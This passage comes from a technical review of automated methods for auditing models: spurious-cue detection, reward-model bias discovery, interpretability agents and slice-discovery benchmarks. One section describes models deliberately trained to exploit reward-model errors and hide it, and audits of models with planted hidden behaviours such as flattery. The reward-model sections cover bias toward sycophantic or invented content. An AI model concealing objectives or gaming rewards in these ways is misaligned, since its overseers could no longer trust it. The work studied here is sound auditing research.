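For example, suppose 30% of all photographs and 50% of the retrieved ones show a smile. The captioner mentions a smile in 80% of photographs that show one (α = 0.8) and 10% of those that don't (β = 0.1). Captions then mention smiles in 31% of all photographs and 45% of the retrieved ones, a shift of 14 percentage points, or 0.7 times the true shift of 20. Captioning errors shrink the observed shift but preserve its direction as long as α is greater than β.

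### When the captioner's errors are uneven

The derivation uses the same α and β for the retrieved photographs as for the whole collection. If the rates among the retrieved photographs are α′ and β′ instead, two more terms appear:

observed shift = (α − β)(p′ − p) + (α′ − α)p′ + (β′ − β)(1 − p′)

The table keeps α = 0.8, β = 0.1 and p = 30% for the whole collection and varies the rest.

| Retrieved photographs | p′ | α′ | β′ | True shift | Observed shift |
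|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates | 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | +20 | +14 |
| Smiles easier to see | 30% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 | +4.5 |
| More false smiles | 30% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | +7 |
| More false smiles, fewer real ones | 25% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −5 | +4 |

In the last row, the method reports the wrong direction even though the captioner is far better than chance in both groups.

Uneven errors are plausible because a search doesn't pick photographs at random. The retrieved faces may be larger and sharper, which makes a smile easier to detect. The search model and the captioner may also make the same mistakes, since both were trained on images paired with text. For example, both could misclassify a slightly open mouth as a smile, and the top of the ranking would then contain many photographs wrongly captioned as smiling.

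Parent and colleagues found that three captioners gave similar results and that the captions roughly matched the known types of jewellery in a collection of product photographs. Neither check compares the captioner's error rate on the retrieved images with its error rate on the rest, which a person could do by labelling a hundred images from each group. Without that comparison, a shift of 18.7 points is still fairly unlikely to come from captioning errors, but a shift of 5 points, the usual minimum for reporting one, could.

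They also prove a bound on the sampling error. With n images in the collection and k retrieved, the observed shift is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

√(½ (1/k + 1/n) ln(4/δ))

of the value from the derivation. For 100 images out of 2,000 and 95% confidence, this comes to 15 points, so the theorem guarantees the direction of only the largest shifts. The smaller ones depend on a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data and doesn't correct for uneven errors either.

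The most convincing result comes from an experiment in which the researchers turned a random half of a collection of television photographs grey and had CLIP search for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was grey, which would happen about one time in a million if colour made no difference. Because the grey photographs were chosen at random, no other property can easily explain the result. The shift for "smiling" has no such support and could come from the lighting or the pose in photographs of smiling people.

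### Cues that make a model report missing objects

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) starts with only the name of an object. GPT-4 lists 32 possible cues, which are things that often appear with the object, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and then removes unsuitable ones. An object detector looks for each remaining cue in a collection of photographs. The program then asks a vision-language model whether it sees the object in the photographs where the detector is most confident of the cue and in those where it is least confident. The *spurious gap* is the difference in the share of "yes" answers between the two groups.

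The gap measures how much the cue helps the model recognise the object if all the photographs contain it, and how often the cue leads the model to detect an object that isn't there if none do. The table gives results for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using the strongest cue for each object and averaging over the objects.

| Model | Recognised, with cue | Recognised, without | Falsely reported, with cue | Falsely reported, without |
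|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2 (11B) | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Ravuru and Srivastava object that this compares different photographs and so measures a correlation. The objection is fair for recognition, because a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or partly hidden. Choosing the strongest cue for each object can also inflate the gaps. If a model recognised 90% of objects whatever the surroundings, comparing 50 photographs with 50 others would still produce gaps by chance, and the largest of 20 such gaps would average about 11 percentage points. On ImageNet, with groups of that size, the recognition gaps ranged from 6.7 to 17.7 points. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that they were statistically significant, but the gaps are probably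 overestimated.

The false reports are stronger evidence because the object is absent, so it can't have been hard to see, and because chance produces much smaller gaps when a model rarely answers "yes". LLaVA reported birds in photographs of feeders, much as ImageNet classifiers had labelled feeders "hummingbird". Qwen3.5, released in 2026, made fewer false reports on COCO than the older models, but it still made over 20 times as many when the cue was present as when it was absent.

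### Biases in reward models

A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. A shortcut in the reward model can therefore carry over into the language model's answers.

Researchers already know several such biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five named in advance: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrites an answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The test compares these two rewritten versions, as the dermatologists' study compared two edited versions of each skin photograph. The tested models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of comparisons. They chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked the list too, so a strong preference is not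 always a fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models, and discovered others related to answer order and the styles of particular language models.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first half of UNMASK to RewardBench2, a collection of answers that people preferred or rejected. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, answers of over 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). In the safety part, answers that refused a request for personal information were more likely to be preferred (odds ratio 161), which may simply mean that refusing was correct. They describe such patterns as known reward-model biases, but they didn't run a reward model. The length pattern is also the opposite of the usual bias, since the models that Bharadwaj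 and colleagues tested tended to choose longer answers.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tested their hypotheses on a reward model directly. A language model reads answers with their scores and suggests features that seem to raise the score. Other language models write versions of each answer with and without the feature. A feature A counts as a bias if

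- the average of (score with A − score without A) is above 0, and
- a separate language model, acting as judge, prefers the version with A less than half the time.

The program keeps the most promising features, has a language model write variations of them and repeats the test. For Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on RewardBench2, this produced 17 candidates, 10 of which passed a final test on new questions.

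One candidate bias concerned questions about invented events, for which the reward model seemed to favour answers that quoted a named official without giving a source. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias and tested invented details of any kind. Such details raised the reward model's score by 2.5 on average, but the judge preferred the answers containing them only 16% of the time. The program's description was correct but covered only a special case of the broader bias.

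*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the test to train the model that writes the hypotheses. This explainer receives two answers, labeled by which scored higher, and suggests features that could account for the difference. Another language model adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher score falls, the explanation passes. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write explanations like those that passed.

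After this training, 38% to 48% of the explanations passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter would pass. The training helps, but more than half of the explanations still fail, so a developer should test each one before acting on it.

He et al. used 50 pairs of answers to identify six possible biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. These include favoring answers that are padded, repeat the user's own details or add a precise range of uncertainty, though such a range could improve an answer if it is right. Training the reward model on counterexamples to these biases raised its score on a test of such tricks from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the biases.

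A language model used as a judge can also miss a bias that it shares. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such judges chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If Wang and colleagues' judge behaved like that, their definition would exclude flattery. *BiasScope* applies a similar cycle of discovery and validation to the judges themselves.

### What the proposer can think of and the test can express

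Each of these methods finds only features that a language model suggests and a program can measure. UNMASK can't express tone or topic as a true-or-false rule about words. SpurLens discards cues such as sunlight because an object detector can't find them reliably, and SPELUNKA depends on what a captioner's output includes. None of UNMASK's 95 candidate rules passed in the part of RewardBench2 that tests whether answers follow precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that they can't tell whether there was nothing to find or their rules couldn't describe what was there.

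Language models suggest features that simpler searches miss. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by how strongly they predicted toxicity, the top ten were all insults. By contrast, UNMASK's rules covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had labelled in the same data, missing only "male" and "female". The results also depend on which language model proposes the features. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, found most of the same MNLI patterns as GPT-4o, but its final ten patterns omitted two that combine words from both sentences.

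Success on a famous dataset is weak evidence that a proposer can find something new. Researchers had documented word overlap and negation as shortcuts in natural language inference by 2019, and GPT-4o's training data may include their papers. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by not telling their language model that the task was to find biases in a reward model.

Their strangest finding was that Skywork-V2-8B often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. The search took this direction only because one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typing error. It first tried spelling mistakes, which lowered the score, and then repeated words, which lowered it further. A later variation, extra spacing, raised the score and led to triple spaces.

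## Agents that design their own experiments on a model

UNMASK, SpurLens and similar methods use a language model to suggest features, but researchers decide beforehand how to test them. An *agent* also designs the tests, and it chooses each one after seeing the result of the last. The agents that audit image classifiers are language models that accept pictures as well as text and can write and run programs. Researchers give the agent access to the classifier and a set of tools, and it works in a loop:

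1. It finds the pictures to which the classifier gives the highest scores and suggests cues that might explain them.
2. It writes a short program that generates or edits pictures to vary a cue, and runs the classifier on them.
3. It compares the scores, drops or revises its hypotheses and designs another experiment.
4. When it has settled on an explanation, it describes the cue in a sentence or two.

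### Experiments on single neurons

This line of work started with MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images, and mostly studied single neurons. It had tools to retrieve the 15 ImageNet pictures that activated a neuron most, generate pictures from a description and edit existing ones. In one experiment, it added antelope horns to a horse, a combination unlikely to appear in any collection of real photographs.

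Another tool used a separate copy of GPT-4V, without access to the earlier experiments, to describe the pictures. This was meant to guard against *confirmation bias*, the tendency to read new results as support for an existing hypothesis.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons that they built to respond to known concepts, such as stripes, or a dog only if there is also a leash. Human judges saw the true concept and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's description in 73% of comparisons with MILAN, an earlier program that uses only the images that activate a neuron most. They preferred it in 53% of comparisons with human experts who used the same tools as MAIA, though the experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons.

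In a second test, the team trained a network to recognise four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against a particular background, which the network could use as a shortcut. They then tested it on pictures with the backgrounds switched. They selected the 50 most informative neurons, and MAIA ran experiments on each to decide whether it responded to the dog regardless of the background. MAIA kept 22, and the team trained a new final layer on those neurons using the same biased data.

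| Neurons used by the final layer | Accuracy with backgrounds switched |
|---|---|
| All 512, original network | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen by a statistical criterion | 75.7% |
| 23 chosen by GPT-4V from the top pictures alone | 69.0% |
| 23 chosen by MILAN | 78.6% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

Almost half the improvement came from narrowing the list to 50 before MAIA ran. But GPT-4V chose badly when it saw only the top pictures, so MAIA's experiments seem to have mattered more than GPT-4V's general knowledge.

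MAIA still needed supervision. It sometimes drew conclusions from very few pictures, and the image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or none at all. The team told MAIA to ask for replacements, such as a plain shirt instead of a bow tie, because these worked better than removals. They also warn that a model may still have problems when MAIA finds none.

### An agent that checks its own conclusion

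*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to search for cues that affect a whole model's score for an object. SAIA tests its conclusion on new pictures and starts again if the conclusion fails.

In one run on teddy bears, SAIA concluded after several experiments that the model favoured bears in educational settings. A separate copy of the language model then wrote ten descriptions of teddy bears in such settings and ten of them elsewhere, and an image generator drew them. If the conclusion were right, the first ten pictures would score high and the others low, but the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear. After receiving the pictures and their scores, SAIA narrowed its explanation to interaction with a child and began another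 round of experiments.

An invented example shows why the first description could look plausible. Suppose the model scores a teddy bear 0.9 if a child is playing with it and 0.1 otherwise. If a child is playing with the bear in six of the ten classroom pictures and three of the ten others, the average scores are 0.58 and 0.34. Classrooms score higher, but the gap is only 0.24, whereas the gap between pictures with and without a child playing would be 0.8. SAIA starts another round when the gap is below a threshold that the researchers set.

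In the new round, the instructions attribute the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make the agent more willing to reject it. SAIA can run for up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. If no description passes, it returns the one that best matched the model's behaviour.

### 130 detectors with a known answer

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 detectors with 18 kinds of reliance, including reliance on the object's colour or material, its surroundings, and the age or sex of the person with it. They made each detector by combining two existing models. In a bird detector that relies on beaches, one model gives a score for the bird and the other checks for a beach. If there is no beach, the detector lowers the score by a set amount. The researchers therefore know what each detector relies on, and they can adjust how strongly it does so.

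They scored descriptions in two ways. The *predictiveness score* is the percentage of pictures that score as the description predicts, out of ten that should score high and ten that should score low. In the teddy bear example, "educational settings" would correctly predict six high scores and seven low ones, or 65%. For the second method, GPT-4 compared two descriptions with the true reliance and chose the one closer to it in meaning.

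SAIA's predictiveness score rose steadily over the rounds and approached that of the true descriptions. SAIA scored higher than MILAN's approach and a version of MAIA with the same language model and tools. Its high scores are partly to be expected, because SAIA revises its descriptions until they pass a very similar test. But it also beat the best of ten separate MAIA runs, chosen by predictiveness score, so its advantage did not come only from having more attempts.

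GPT-4 favored SAIA's descriptions by a smaller margin. For detectors with a strong reliance, it preferred SAIA's description to each alternative 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

The test was also easier than a search for an unknown shortcut, because another model could recognise each planted cue from a short phrase. SAIA also had instructions to consider settings and demographic traits, which account for many of the 130 detectors.

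Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, a model that locates objects in driving scenes. They checked the resulting descriptions on both generated and real pictures. The table gives average scores with and without the cue.

| Model and object | Cue | Generated pictures | Real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
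| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The pedestrian result would matter most in a car, since people also cross where there is no crosswalk. The description does predict the scores on the real pictures, but these pictures show different scenes, and people on crosswalks may also be closer to the camera or less often hidden.

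### Detectors that rely on two attributes

Another ten detectors each relied on two attributes. Five gave a high score only when both were present, for example when a bench was wooden and on a beach. The other five gave a high score when either was present.

| Detectors | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both attributes needed | MAIA | 0 | 4 | 1 |
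| Either attribute enough | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either attribute enough | MAIA | 0 | 2 | 3 |

SAIA's check helps when a high score requires both attributes. If SAIA has found only that the bench must be wooden, some wooden benches in the new pictures will still score low, and SAIA can look for what those benches lack.

Cases where either of two attributes is enough for a high score are harder because changing one at a time may have no effect. If an agent starts with a wooden bench on a beach and changes only the wood to metal or only the beach to a park, the score stays high. It drops only when the agent makes both changes. An agent that tries each change separately could conclude that neither attribute matters.

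Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA probably stops once it has found one attribute. That can explain only one of its four failures, because in the other three it found neither attribute. For the bench detector, it reported a preference for traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, perhaps because such benches are often wooden. The percentages (80% and 20% for SAIA) are very rough because there were only five detectors of each type.

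### Broken image generation

An agent's conclusions depend on its tools, so Li and colleagues tested SAIA with a faulty image generator. In half the calls, they replaced SAIA's description with an empty one, so the generator returned an unrelated picture. SAIA detected the fault in 80% of these corrupted trials. It then ignored the bad pictures or changed its method, for example by editing a real photograph instead of generating an image.

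A second experiment tested a subtler fault than unrelated pictures, using a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man. Whenever SAIA's prompt said "a person", the researchers changed the word to "man" in a fixed share of cases and to "woman" in the rest. SAIA found the right answer at all five settings, from no men to only men, but needed more rounds when the generator favoured men. Even without this change, the generator almost always drew a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie. When nearly every picture shows a man, the agent gets few low scores to indicate that the man matters, so it has to come up with the test of requesting a woman without that clue.

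### Features of language models

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies the same loop to features inside language models, mostly sparse autoencoder features. Its system, InterpAgent, has one agent that searches for features and another that explains them.

A user asks for features related to a subject such as Spanish. The search agent runs the model being studied on prompts about that subject and on other prompts, then uses a statistical test to find features that are more active on the first set. A language model reviews these candidates and discards most of them, keeping between 0.2% and 4% in the tests on language families. Because the search needs prompts already sorted by subject, it can find the features behind a known subject but can't discover a subject nobody has thought of. *SAEScientist-Bench*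 (2026) sets agents a similar task, with 20 concepts to find among more than 131,000 features.

The explaining agent starts with a label and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar controls that shouldn't. It measures the feature's activity on each prompt, scores the label on seven metrics and revises it. One feature's original label described knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but prompts based on that label activated the feature no more than the controls did. The revised label described informal French in discussions of technology, and prompts based on it activated the feature clearly more than the controls did.

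The overall results are less convincing than this example. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and the result for GPT-4o mini is below it. The revisions may still be better, but a fairer test would compare the original with one final label.

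In another experiment, the search agent found two of the four neurons that researchers had identified by hand as responding to quotation marks in Python code. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that agents can reproduce a published analysis from memory. The agent probably didn't do that here, because a statistical test picked the neurons. However, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had supplied groups of prompts with single and double quotation marks, so the agent didn't have to work out that quotation marks were worth investigating.

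### Searching for planted behaviour in language models

Other exercises plant a behaviour in a language model instead of a shortcut, and finding it is a similar problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on documents describing 52 invented errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so, and it came to exploit the other five as well. Four teams looked for the problem without knowing what it was. Three had the training data and found the documents describing the errors, the fastest after one person had worked for 90 minutes. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed after more than 70 researcher-hours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an agent instead of human teams and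 tested it on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The success rate was 35.5% with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which another language model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue. No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training in concealment.

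### Expectations and unfinished searches

An agent can sometimes guess a shortcut without running any experiments, because the shortcut matches what is common in the world. For example, a language model might guess that an apron detector relies on the wearer being a woman. Li and colleagues therefore included detectors with the opposite pattern, such as one that favours aprons on men and one that favours glasses on young people. SAIA's descriptions predicted these detectors' scores less well, though they still improved with each round. Li and colleagues think the language model's expectations probably limited the hypotheses it considered and led to confirmation bias. An agent could similarly miss a real shortcut that runs against a stereotype.

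Agents can also misread direct evidence. One AuditBench model became increasingly enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. Summaries of test conversations described the change, but the agents mistook this planted behaviour for sycophancy.

Giving the agent more tools doesn't necessarily make its search more thorough. When it had a tool for making the audited model continue raw text, it never used the tool in two thirds of its attempts. When it could read summaries of earlier test conversations, it sent the audited model about a third as many prompts as it did without them. In half of those attempts, it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised on its own. Overall, the summaries lowered its success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%.

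### Cost and repeated runs

A full ten-round SAIA run costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. At three rounds of 15 minutes per class, all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 750 hours on one graphics card and cost about $900. In the study by Neuhaus and colleagues, a researcher labelled components for the same classes in about 13 hours. SAIA also tests its conclusion, but because it takes much longer, it would make sense to use it on classes that a faster method has flagged.

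Explaining one language-model feature with InterpAgent and GPT-4o mini took 13 calls to the model and cost 0.6 cents, 34 times as much as writing a label once. Explaining all the features of a million-feature autoencoder this way would cost about $6,100.

These figures are for single runs, and runs on the same model can give different answers. One AuditBench model argued against AI regulation when asked about specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder's features.

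If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, four independent attempts have a 94% chance of at least one success. If each has a one in 16 chance, it takes 11 attempts to reach 51%, and those attempts would produce up to 110 guesses. In AuditBench, the researchers know which guess is right, but a developer auditing a real model would have to test the guesses.

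## Experiments with planted failure groups

Researchers test slice discovery methods much as AuditBench tests auditing agents. They plant a failure in a model, run the method and check whether it finds that failure. This requires a property already labelled in the data, such as whether an X-ray shows a drain, and a model that does worse either on examples with the property or on examples without it. The method receives the model and the examples but not the labels for that property.

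The usual score is precision-at-10, the share of a group's top ten examples that belong to the planted slice, taken from the best-matching group. Suppose the planted slice consists of X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain, and a method returns five groups. If the top ten X-rays in the five groups include 3, 9, 0, 2 and 1 from the slice, the method scores 0.9. This rule favours methods that return many groups. If a fifth of all the X-rays belonged to the slice and the groups were random, a single group would score 0.20 on average, the best of four 0.33 and the best of ten 0.41.

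A method can also score low when it finds a real failure group other than the planted one. For example, the same classifier might do badly on blurred films, a weakness that nobody planned or labelled. If a method returns ten blurred films that the classifier got wrong, and two of them happen to lack a drain, it scores 0.2.

### 1,235 planted slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a large test of this kind to evaluate Domino. They started with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity that already had detailed labels, and altered the training data in one of three ways:

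- For a *rare* slice, they reduced a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class.
- For a *correlation* slice, they selected examples so that the label correlated with another property, with a strength between 0.2 and 0.8.
- For a *mislabelled* slice, they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass.

They trained a separate network on each altered dataset and kept the network only if its accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower inside the slice than outside.

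| | Rare | Correlation | Mislabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| Brain recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

A trained network may also have unplanned weaknesses, so the team ran more tests with simulated models. A simulated model draws its answers at random, without using the picture, and is right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% or 80% outside it, depending on the kind of data. Its other errors follow no pattern, so a method that returns a different group is almost certainly wrong. But a simulated model has no embeddings, and its drop in accuracy is probably larger than in most trained networks.

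Domino found 36% of the 1,235 planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In some of the cases counted as misses, it may have found a real weakness that nobody had planted.

With simulated models, Domino's precision-at-10 on photographs was 0.57 using CLIP embeddings, about 0.48 using BiT, a large network trained on images alone, and about 0.34 using a network with random weights, so a score of 0.3 can mean very little. Embeddings trained on medical reports together with images or signals also did best on X-rays (0.77, against 0.70 for BiT) and brain recordings (0.70, against 0.53).

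The results were different for trained networks, which are a more realistic test. On photographs, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own embeddings by nearly 15 points. The main reason to prefer CLIP to BiT here is that it can also name the slice. Domino ranked the right name or a synonym first for only 35% to 41% of the slices, but included one in its top ten phrases for 57% of rare slices, 49% of mislabelled slices and 55% of correlation slices.

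### A simple list of errors

Domino's mixture model did well on rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, with a precision-at-10 of 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next-best method. But Domino scored lower on correlation slices, the kind that shortcuts cause, than a plain list of the confusion matrix's cells, which doesn't use embeddings. The list also scored well on correlation slices in X-rays and brain recordings.

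In the invented hospital, where none of the missed patients had a drain, any ten misses would score 1.0. A less extreme model might miss 70% of the 40 collapsed lungs without a drain and 10% of the 160 with one. It would then miss 28 without a drain and 16 with one, so ten misses picked at random would still score about 0.64 on average.

This list would not help a developer notice the drain. A high precision-at-10 on correlation slices may therefore mean only that the method has listed errors of one type, so it should be compared with the score that a plain list of errors would get. Correlation slices make up 57% of the 1,235 settings, yet the later comparisons of InfEmbed, GH-ESD and CB-SLICE with older methods all leave out this baseline.

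Wang and colleagues ran InfEmbed, which groups errors by the training examples that influenced them, on the same 1,235 trained networks. Each table cell gives Domino's precision-at-10, followed by InfEmbed's.

| | Rare | Correlation | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.73 |
| Brain recordings | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.81 |

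InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine cells. The largest gain was for rare slices in photographs. For shortcuts in chest X-rays, the gain was only 0.02.

### Several weak spots at once

Domino's test planted one weakness in each model. SpotCheck, by Plumb and colleagues, plants up to three and uses drawings simple enough for the researchers to know every weakness. The network's task is to decide whether a drawing contains a square. The drawings may also contain rectangles, circles or text, and the objects vary in size, colour and texture. Each weakness is defined by a combination of five to seven such features, for example drawings with a speckled background, a striped orange square and orange text.

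To create a weak spot, the team gave every training picture in it the wrong label. The resulting networks were about 99% accurate outside the weak spots and almost always wrong inside them, which leaves little room for unplanned weaknesses. Because the list of weak spots is complete, Plumb and colleagues could also count false finds, using these definitions:

- A returned group *belongs* to a weak spot if at least 80% of its pictures come from that weak spot.
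- A weak spot is *covered* if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its pictures.
- The *discovery rate* is the share of weak spots that the method covers.
- The *false discovery rate* is the share of returned groups that belong to no weak spot.

Suppose a weak spot contains 100 pictures, and a method returns three groups that don't overlap. Group A has 50 pictures, 45 of them from the weak spot. Group B has 60, with 10 from the weak spot, and group C has 40, with 38 from it. A and C belong to the weak spot and together contain 83 of its pictures, so the method has covered it. B doesn't belong to any weak spot, so the false discovery rate is one third. Precision-at-10 doesn't account for B or for the 17 weak-spot pictures missing from A and C.

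The published false discovery rates make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they count only as many groups from the top of a method's list as it needed to reach its discovery rate, and they leave out networks for which it found nothing. The table gives averages over 100 networks trained on drawings, and discovery rates from a second experiment with photographs. Barlow is an older method that fits a decision tree to the embeddings of an adversarially trained network.

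| Method | Discovery rate, drawings | False discovery rate, drawings | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The drop on photographs is larger than it looks because the team had lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. Nobody could calculate a false discovery rate for the photograph experiments, since a network trained on real photographs may have weaknesses that no one has listed.

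Domino did worse than Spotlight on drawings but much better on photographs, partly because it uses embeddings from CLIP, which was trained mostly on photographs. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the network's own embeddings instead, its discovery rate on drawings rose from 0.64 to 0.80.

InfEmbed reached a discovery rate of 0.91 on SpotCheck's drawings, but its false discovery rate of 0.15 was the highest of any method. Wang and colleagues reported an uncertainty of 0.09 for the discovery rate, so InfEmbed's lead over PlaneSpot, which scored 0.85 in their comparison, could be chance. They also used only some of SpotCheck's features, but their figures for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino match those that Plumb and colleagues published for the full set, so InfEmbed may have had an easier task.

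### Why the methods failed

All the methods covered a smaller share of the weak spots when a network had more of them, and false finds became more common. A frequent cause was merging several weak spots into one group. Of the pictures in weak spots that PlaneSpot failed to cover, 57% were in merged groups and about 42% were in groups with too many pictures from outside any weak spot.

When PlaneSpot merged weak spots, the cause was usually its clustering step rather than its embeddings. Plumb and colleagues looked at ten networks where this had happened, and in eight the weak spots were clearly separate on PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, so a person looking at the map might have told them apart.

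More specific weak spots were harder to find for every method except Spotlight. All the methods had trouble finding weak spots that depended on the square's position.

The settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. Spotlight's discovery rate was 0.88 with a minimum region size of 1% or 2% of the data, but only 0.49 at 0.5% and 0.48 at 4%. Even the 1% and 2% settings differed in which weak spots they found. For Domino, raising γ from 5 to 10 increased the rate from 0.48 to 0.72. Plumb and colleagues chose the settings using 20 extra networks with known weak spots, but a developer with a real model doesn't have such networks. The scores for drawings therefore show how well the methods can work after being tuned on similar problems.

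### Weaknesses that don't take hold

Planting a weak spot can be difficult. On SpotCheck's drawings, mislabelling every training picture in a weak spot always worked. Mislabelling half of them produced all the intended weak spots in 36 of 50 networks, and mislabelling 30% did so in only five. Leaving the pictures out of training never worked, because the networks handled the missing combinations well.

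In the experiments with photographs, the team discarded 25 of the 90 networks because they had not learned every planted weakness. Networks more often failed to learn specific weaknesses, such as elephants with people, than general ones, such as zebras. The remaining networks therefore had a larger share of the weaknesses that are easier to find.

Training data in which every picture of some kind has the wrong label is presumably rare outside such experiments. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether weaknesses planted this way resemble natural ones.

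### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with older methods on four datasets that each contain two known error slices. CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts before the label. The older methods also work on ordinary networks, so the table gives their precision-at-10 on those networks. It also gives Domino's precision-at-10 on concept bottleneck models, where the ranges cover two ways of training the models.

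| Dataset | Spotlight, ordinary | GEORGE, ordinary | HiBug2, ordinary | Domino, ordinary | Domino, concept | CB-SLICE, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.78–0.83 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63–0.64 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.41–0.44 | 0.95–1.00 |

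The last column isn't directly comparable with the results for the ordinary networks, because the concept networks mostly failed more badly on the planted slices, which probably made those slices easier to find. For example, the ordinary network recognised 68% of cats photographed outdoors, while the two concept networks recognised 56% and 38%.

CB-SLICE also had advantages over Domino on the same concept networks. It received only the misclassified pictures, and its list of concepts included the planted cues, such as the background behind a bird or the colour red on a digit. It had more chances at a good match because it returned 7 to 16 groups, compared with Domino's 2 to 7. These advantages probably don't account for the whole gap. HiBug2 also received the concept labels and did much worse, and extra groups alone would add only about 0.1 in the random example above.

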